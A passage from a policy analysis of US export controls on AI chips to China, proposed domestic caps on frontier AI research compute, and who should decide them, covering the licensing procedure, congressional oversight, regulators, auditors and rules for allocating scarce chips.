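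The November rule has moved policy towards the strict scenario. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, that data-center operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips, and that banks have frozen loans for related projects. But they point out that Chinese companies can still legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad.

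The 2027 estimate matters most for a domestic limit, because SB 27 would start that April. A 12-to-1 ratio would leave far more room to cut American R&D compute than a 6-to-1 ratio. So if the government wants to limit its own developers, it has a stronger reason to enforce the controls on China first.

### Do the controls help Huawei?

Jensen Huang and others argue that tighter controls push China to become self-reliant and deprive the United States of the influence it gets from Chinese dependence on American chips. Huawei's sales give this some support. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Huawei expects its revenue from AI chips to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026. Beijing's pressure on companies to avoid Nvidia accounts for part of that increase.

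The controls could also improve Huawei's software. Nvidia's programming tools are good partly because leading AI developers have spent years finding faults in them. When DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips, it could not complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia's chips. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to find and fix more of the software's problems as shortages force more of them to use Huawei's chips.

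But more customers do not help Huawei much while it lacks memory, because it can already sell more chips than it can make. Nvidia's sales to China therefore mostly add to the country's compute rather than replace Huawei's. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* calculates that H200 sales at the maximum the January rule allows would increase China's total processing power in 2026 by more than 250%. The Institute for Progress estimated that with no exports or smuggling, the United States would gain 31 times as much new compute as China in 2026, and that sales of the more powerful B30A would have reduced that to less than four times. Actual sales have been far smaller than in either group's high scenario.

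The controls therefore slow China over the next few years, which is the period that matters for a temporary domestic limit. Their effect after 2030 is much harder to predict, because by then China may have its own advanced lithography machines, and Huawei plans to stack layers of logic to make up for its larger transistors. Even if Huang is right that strict controls make Chinese chipmaking grow quickly, Rhodium Group's figures give a five-to-one American compute lead in 2030, the same as under a transactional policy with slow Chinese growth. On those figures, strict controls would not leave the United States with a smaller lead in 2030, and the lead would be much larger in 2027.

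### Chinese models in American data centers

American compute also helps Chinese developers reach customers. Because many Chinese models are open-weight, an American company can download one and sell access to it. At least 16 providers based outside China, including Amazon, offer DeepSeek's latest model, according to *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026). Moonshot requires companies that serve Kimi K3 and have more than $20 million in annual sales to negotiate terms with it, so some of the revenue goes back to China.

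This does not give Chinese developers chips for training, and the revenue is still modest. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. But a cap on American R&D could increase that revenue. If American models improved more slowly, customers would have less reason to pay extra for them, and providers could use some of the available compute to serve Chinese models instead.

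Some analysts think Beijing cares more about this competition for users than about having the most advanced models. Brookings describes China's aim as using AI throughout its industry and public services rather than building human-level AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* suggests that China could accept being one or two years behind in models if it put them to work faster in robots, drones and weapons. An R&D cap that gave American customers more compute might help the United States in that kind of competition, though the extra compute would not itself increase robot production.

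### If China accepted comparable limits

The size of the American lead limits how long the United States can slow down alone. An agreement with China would remove that limit. If both countries halved their rate of progress, the gap would stay the same, and neither would have to speed up again because the other was catching up. Lifland and colleagues think the United States could gain at most about a year by slowing down alone, but years or even decades through an agreement.

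The two governments would first have to agree on what counts as comparable limits. If each limited R&D to 25% of its compute, the United States would keep its large advantage, and China might refuse. An equal ceiling on the size of training runs, as in MIRI's draft treaty, would remove much of the American advantage. China would probably also ask for relief from export controls as part of the deal. Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping the controls in place.

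The American compute lead would make cheating less dangerous. Suppose both countries agreed to use at most 25% of their compute for R&D, and China secretly used all of its compute for R&D. If the United States had nine times as much compute as China, China would still have less than half as much R&D compute. If the United States had five times as much, China would have four fifths as much R&D compute, and better methods could make up the difference. Each country would therefore want inspectors to have more access to the other's data centers than a domestic rule would require, and negotiating that access would take time. The Institute for Progress proposes starting to prepare for verification in the existing dialogue with China.

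A long agreement would also create a new danger. Both countries might keep accumulating chips that they were not allowed to use for research, and if the agreement collapsed, they could switch them all to research at once. Progress might then be faster than if there had never been an agreement. A domestic limit carries less of this risk because it would probably be shorter.

The United States can set a limit before reaching an agreement with China. Lifland and colleagues suggest tightening the American rules if China adopts similar ones and relaxing them if China speeds up. China might also slow down without a treaty, for its own safety. But a limit that depends on Chinese behaviour requires good information about Chinese laboratories, and most of the evidence today comes from models they have chosen to release.

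## Who would decide, and what would keep them in check?

The president has final authority over export licences, and courts can review very little of what he and his officials decide. Nobody now has the job of limiting domestic compute. Bills in Congress would give it to the Commerce Department, and SB 27 would give it to California's emergency agency. Either agency could favour its friends, and the largest AI companies would try to influence both, so the safeguards matter at least as much as the choice of agency.

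### How four departments decide on a licence

Suppose Nvidia applies to sell 10,000 H200s to a company in Shanghai. An executive order that President Clinton signed in 1995 sets out the procedure:

1. BIS has nine days to send the application to the State, Defense and Energy departments. State considers foreign policy, Defense considers military uses and Energy considers nuclear ones.
2. Each department has 30 days to recommend approval or refusal. If a department does not reply, BIS assumes that it has no objection.
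3. If the departments disagree, the case goes to the Operating Committee. Its chair, a Commerce official, hears all the departments but makes the decision alone.
4. A department that objects to the result has five days to appeal to a committee of assistant secretaries, which decides by majority vote.
5. The next appeal goes to the heads of the departments, who also vote, and the last goes to the president.

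The whole procedure should take no more than 90 days, apart from some permitted pauses. The Defense Department can delay a sale and require more senior officials to review it, but cannot veto it. Everyone who could settle a dispute over a sale works for the same president, who can also rewrite the procedure.

If BIS intends to refuse Nvidia a license, it tells the company why and gives it 20 days to respond. Nvidia can then appeal to the under secretary who runs BIS. It would have little hope in court, because ECRA exempts licensing from the law that normally lets judges overturn an agency's arbitrary decisions. A company can still argue that BIS violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded its powers. Esquel, a Hong Kong textile group, made such an argument after BIS put one of its subsidiaries on the Entity List in July 2020. Two years later, a federal appeals court refused to suspend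 the listing.

Even this narrow review helps only companies that BIS has turned down. Someone who thinks a licence is too dangerous has no practical way to challenge it, and usually won't know about it, because ECRA keeps applications confidential.

### Payment for permission

President Trump made the main decisions on the H20 and the H200 himself. In August 2025 he told reporters that he had asked Jensen Huang for 20% of Nvidia's revenue from H20 sales to China, and that Huang had bargained him down to 15%. Later that month Nvidia told investors that the government had published no rule requiring the payment. Trump also announced the 25% charge on the H200 before the government gave it a legal basis as a tariff. The four departments still review each application, but their heads know which decision the president wants.

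The amount the government could collect from these sales has grown. A 15% share of the $50 million of H20s that Nvidia sold in the quarter to October 2025 would have been $7.5 million. A 25% share of the $2.4 billion of Hopper chips in its November 2026 results would be up to $600 million, more than twice BIS's annual budget. The money goes to the Treasury, so the administration gains when BIS approves a sale, though BIS itself gains nothing directly.

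A president can also loosen chip controls in exchange for something other than money. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July 2025 that the resumption of H20 sales to China was part of a deal over rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers badly needed. ECRA allows controls for foreign policy as well as national security, so a trade like this is probably lawful, and it may be wise. But there is no published standard for judging it, as there is for a chip's TPP, so an outsider cannot check whether the trade was a good one.

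Bargaining also makes policy hard to predict. The November 2026 rule on rental came out the same week Trump was due to visit China, while his administration was divided over chip sales, according to Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026).

### What a congressional veto would change

The AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress 30 days to stop a licence for chips going to China. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the Senate version, *S. 4456* (2026). To stop a licence, Congress would have to pass a joint resolution, which needs the president's signature, and he would presumably veto one that blocked a sale he wanted. Overriding the veto would take two thirds of each house, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone voted. Congress can't give itself a way around the president, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983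 that it cannot overturn executive decisions without presenting its resolution to him.

Congress has had a similar power over arms sales for decades and has never used it to block a sale. In 2019 both houses voted to stop sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Trump vetoed the resolutions, and the Senate failed to override him.

Advance notice would still be useful to Congress. Administrations have delayed or changed arms sales when senior members of Congress objected in private, and the same might happen with chips. At present Congress mostly asks questions afterwards. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Lutnick is due before the Senate Banking Committee on 17 December, as Congress looks into how Nvidia's chips reached Megaspeed.

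### A regulator in the Commerce Department

A domestic regulator would face much stricter court review than BIS does. Unless Congress exempts it, a federal agency has to publish its proposed rules, consider comments and give reasons, and a judge can set aside an arbitrary decision.

There are three main federal proposals. All would create a regulator for frontier AI in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues describe how they differ:

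- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. Private verification organisations would do the testing.
- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act also relies on private verifiers, but sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would set binding standards. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone used them, including the company's own staff.

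Of the three proposals, only the SAFE AI Act deals directly with pacing. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, make companies set and keep to limits on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is one of those inputs, so CAISI could probably cap R&D compute without another act of Congress. The Commerce Secretary's power to order emergency halts would take effect almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. None of the proposals is law, and their sponsors will have to start again when the new Congress meets in January.

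*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) warns that a federal requirement to test models before release would be only as strong as the ability of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to keep up with every release. It suggests that, with about five frontier developers to cover, government testers could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

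The Commerce Department also has a conflict of interest. Its job is to help American companies sell their products, and its secretary takes part in trade talks in which chips are a bargaining tool. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict because it both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Congress split it up in 1974 and gave safety regulation to a separate commission whose members serve fixed terms. A commission like that would now be less protected from the president, because in 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump remove members of several independent agencies while they challenged their dismissals in court.

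### California's emergency office

Under SB 27, the Governor's Office of Emergency Services would review the R&D cap and the waiting period every quarter. The office mainly deals with earthquakes, wildfires and floods. It already receives the safety incident reports that SB 53 requires, but it would have to hire people who understand AI training. Its director answers to the governor, who might worry about losing AI companies and the taxes they pay.

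The office would be independent of Washington, so a White House that wanted chip revenue or a trade deal could not order it to relax the cap. State courts could probably review its decisions, since the bill requires the office to make findings before it acts. Congress could still overrule the office with a federal law.

### Who pays the auditors?

Many of the proposals depend on outside auditors. A White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. Amodei wants evaluators from outside groups such as METR to work inside each company with much the same access as employees, and Anthropic has voluntarily begun to allow this.

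In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that such evaluators would stay independent. He points out that bank supervisors, whom Amodei cites as a precedent, have power because the government requires banks to admit them. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and he expects that an evaluator who sat next to the company's engineers and earned a fifth as much would eventually apply to join them. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

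Amodei partly answers this objection in his November essay, which proposes requiring embedded evaluators by law. But a legal requirement does not settle who chooses or pays the evaluators, and there is good evidence that this matters. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment with 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where each factory normally hired its own pollution auditor. For about half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the standard, and their factories went on to pollute less. Judging an AI developer's safety is much harder than reading a pollution meter, but evaluators would face the same temptation to please whoever pays them.

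Congress took a similar approach after Enron. It kept private auditors but created a board to inspect them, funded by a levy on listed companies. It also barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audited. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, an under secretary of commerce would have licensed and overseen the verifiers, according to Office of Representative Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). But if developers could still choose among licensed verifiers, the verifiers would have a reason to be lenient.

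Some supporters see competition as an advantage. Andrew Freedman, who runs the non-profit group Fathom, wants a "competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes", in a statement that Capitol Releases reproduces. That could work for common failures, such as models that leak customers' data, but it would work badly for rare catastrophes because a careless verifier could have a clean record for years.

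### The companies themselves

Companies now decide how much compute to use and what to use it for. They know more about their models than any regulator could, and they can act within hours. But each company gains by moving faster than its competitors, and only its own board and investors can readily overrule it.

Some company leaders agree that this isn't enough. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, wrote in December that governments will need to "define the safe frontier for AI development in law" in 2027, according to Newsweek. In September a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Public Citizen asked the Senate to have the government, not companies, set binding standards. Its letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), also called for independent audits that companies could not refuse.

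| Decider | Legal authority | Expertise | Independence | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIS and three other departments, for exports | Yes, under ECRA | Strong on chips and weapons | Little from the president | The president, Congress and, rarely, courts |
| New Commerce regulator | Needs a federal law | Some at CAISI, which would have to grow | From companies, but not from the president | The president, Congress and courts |
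| California's Office of Emergency Services | Needs SB 27 | Strong on disasters, little on AI | From Washington, but not from the governor | The governor, the legislature, courts and Congress |
| Independent auditors | Only what a contract or law gives them | Strong, but there are few of them | Depends on who chooses and pays them | The company or the regulator |
| AI companies | Yes, over their own chips | Strongest | None | Their boards and investors |

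A combination would probably work better than any of these alone. A regulator could set the limit and assign the auditors, the auditors could report what they found to both the regulator and the company, and a court could settle disputes.

### Dividing 100,000 chips

The question of how officials should divide chips among buyers would arise if the government allocated chips under the Defense Production Act, or if a new law capped the number sold each year. The three federal proposals and SB 27 would not have officials do this. Suppose an agency has 100,000 B200s to distribute and four applicants request a total of 200,000. A leading laboratory wants 120,000, a start-up and a university consortium want 20,000 each, and the Defense Department wants 40,000.

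| Rule | Laboratory | Start-up | Universities | Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 100,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal caps | 30,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 |
| Proportional cuts | 60,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Safety record | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| Public need | 40,000 | 0 | 20,000 | 40,000 |

The price row assumes that the laboratory would pay up to $50,000 a chip, the Defense Department $45,000, the start-up $40,000 and the universities $15,000. The laboratory wins every chip at just over $45,000. An auction needs no official to judge the buyers' merits, so it leaves little room for favouritism. But bids depend on how much money a buyer has as well as how useful the chips would be. At $45,000 a chip, the sale would bring in $1.5 billion more than at today's price of about $30,000, and lawmakers would have to decide whether Nvidia or the public gets the difference.

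Under equal caps, nobody may have more than 30,000 chips, the highest cap the supply allows. The start-up and the universities get everything they asked for. The rule is simple, but the laboratory could set up several subsidiaries and claim a share for each, so the agency would have to count companies with a common owner as one.

Proportional cuts would give each applicant half of its request, but they would also reward exaggeration. If the laboratory asked for 240,000 chips instead of 120,000, its share would rise from 60,000 to 75,000, and the start-up's would fall from 10,000 to 6,250. The others would soon inflate their requests too. The agency could base the cuts on each applicant's past use instead, but that would favour the largest existing users.

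The result under the safety rule depends on how the agency treats applicants without a record. In the table, the laboratory has had a serious incident in the past year, so it goes to the back of the queue and gets the 20,000 chips that the others leave. If the agency instead required several years of independent audits, the laboratory might be the only applicant to qualify and could take all 100,000. Punishing incidents would also encourage companies to hide them. American aviation reduces that problem by usually not penalising pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes to a NASA programme. A chip agency could similarly penalise a concealed incident much more heavily than a self-reported one.

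Public need is the most attractive rule in principle and the easiest to abuse. The table shows the result if officials put defense and university research first, then the laboratory because hospitals use its models, and leave out the start-up because it makes a shopping assistant. Other officials might decide that the start-up would give the laboratory useful competition. The agency would have to publish its ranking before it saw the applications, because otherwise it could write the ranking to suit the applicants it preferred.

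All the rules except price give buyers a reason to resell. The start-up could buy 20,000 chips at $30,000 each and sell them to the laboratory for $50,000 each, a profit of $400 million. A ban on resale would have to cover rental too, since the start-up could otherwise keep the chips and rent them to the laboratory.

The United States has already tried several of these methods with radio spectrum. The Federal Communications Commission first held slow, expensive hearings to choose the most deserving applicants. In the 1980s it gave out many mobile phone licences by lottery, and speculators entered in huge numbers. One group won the licence for Cape Cod and sold it to a telephone company for about $41 million. Congress authorised auctions in 1993, and they became the main method for commercial licences. The government kept some frequencies for the military and other public users.

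A chip agency could copy that mixture. It might reserve 20,000 chips for the Defense Department and 10,000 for universities, then auction the other 70,000 to companies that met a published safety standard, limiting how many each company could win. The reservations would still be political choices, but Congress could make them openly and in advance.

### Favouritism

Officials with wide discretion tend to favour political friends. Veljko Fotak and colleagues studied companies that sought exemptions from Trump's first-term tariffs on Chinese goods. Companies that had donated to Republicans were more likely to get one, and those that had donated to Democrats were less likely. Officials allocating chips would be just as tempted to play favourites, because a place in the queue can be worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

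Published criteria are the obvious safeguard, but the government has not always provided them. After the Commerce Department restricted exports of two Anthropic models on 12 June 2026, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House had to ask what legal authority, technical evaluations and review process it had used (Office of Congressman Sam Liccardo, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, 2026). In August, five Democratic senators complained that the standards for judging a model's risk to national security were opaque (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026) asks which agencies and officials make the decisions, and names seven candidates.

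Criteria help only if outsiders can see how officials apply them. An agency could publish each decision with its reasons and the number of chips, leaving out trade secrets, so that a rejected start-up could compare its treatment with a competitor's. The start-up would also need to be able to appeal to someone other than the official who refused it or that official's boss, which appeals within BIS don't allow.

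### Incumbents writing the rules

In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it could make a dangerous model's release harder to prevent than it is now. Karpf complains more broadly that Amodei consistently supports the kinds of regulation that give Anthropic an advantage, such as tests it already performs.

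Amodei's November essay takes a stronger position than the one Hashim found in the draft. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages in which he writes that a federal bill should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that compliance should not protect companies from lawsuits. That is some evidence against Karpf's view, since both positions could cost Anthropic money. But lawmakers should not depend on any company to draft their bills if one company can offer them such different proposals within weeks.

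Lawmakers still need technical advice, and much of the expertise is inside the companies. They could require every company that proposes bill text to publish it, and they could consult start-ups and universities too. They could also require officials to sell their AI shares before taking the job and to wait a year or two before joining a company they had regulated. These rules for officials are common elsewhere in government, but they would make it harder to recruit people who could earn several times as much in industry.

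Thresholds also need regular review. A limit that covers only the five largest developers today could catch a growing start-up two years later, and those five developers would have little reason to ask for a change. An expiry date would force the legislature to reconsider the law, though it would also give lobbyists a regular chance to weaken it.

### Power in too few hands

An agency that could halt a model or cut off a company's chips could use that power against a critic. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in February 2026 showed that an argument over contract terms can quickly turn into a threat. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors promise "targeted emergency authority" and due process (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). How well these safeguards protect companies will depend on how long an emergency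 order lasts and how soon a judge reviews it.

Ordinary lawsuits are too slow. Esquel waited two years for its appeal ruling, and an AI company denied new chips for that long would fall far behind its competitors. Surveillance law offers a faster model. In an emergency the attorney general can authorise wiretapping of a suspected foreign agent, but must apply to a special court within seven days. The court's judges can see secret evidence, which an AI case might also involve. A halt order could similarly lapse after a week unless a judge extended it. The hearing would be one-sided if the company could not see the evidence, so the court would need a lawyer with security clearance to argue the company's case.

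An expiry date is a weaker check when the official who benefits from a power can also renew it. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979, and presidents have renewed it every year since. A cap or an allocation plan should therefore end unless the legislature votes to continue it.

Too little government control is also dangerous, because one company could end up with most of the compute. In the example, the laboratory that won all 100,000 chips could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 13 days, while the start-up could not train at all. A limit on each company's share would prevent this, and antitrust law could deal with a company that bought its competitors to get around the limit.

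Safety rules could concentrate power too. If only one developer met the standard, it alone would have the government's permission to advance, and it would probably work closely with the officials who had approved it. The regulator could reduce this danger by giving the same permission to any company that met the published standard and setting a deadline for deciding on each application. It could also require the approved developer to share its safety methods so others could qualify sooner.
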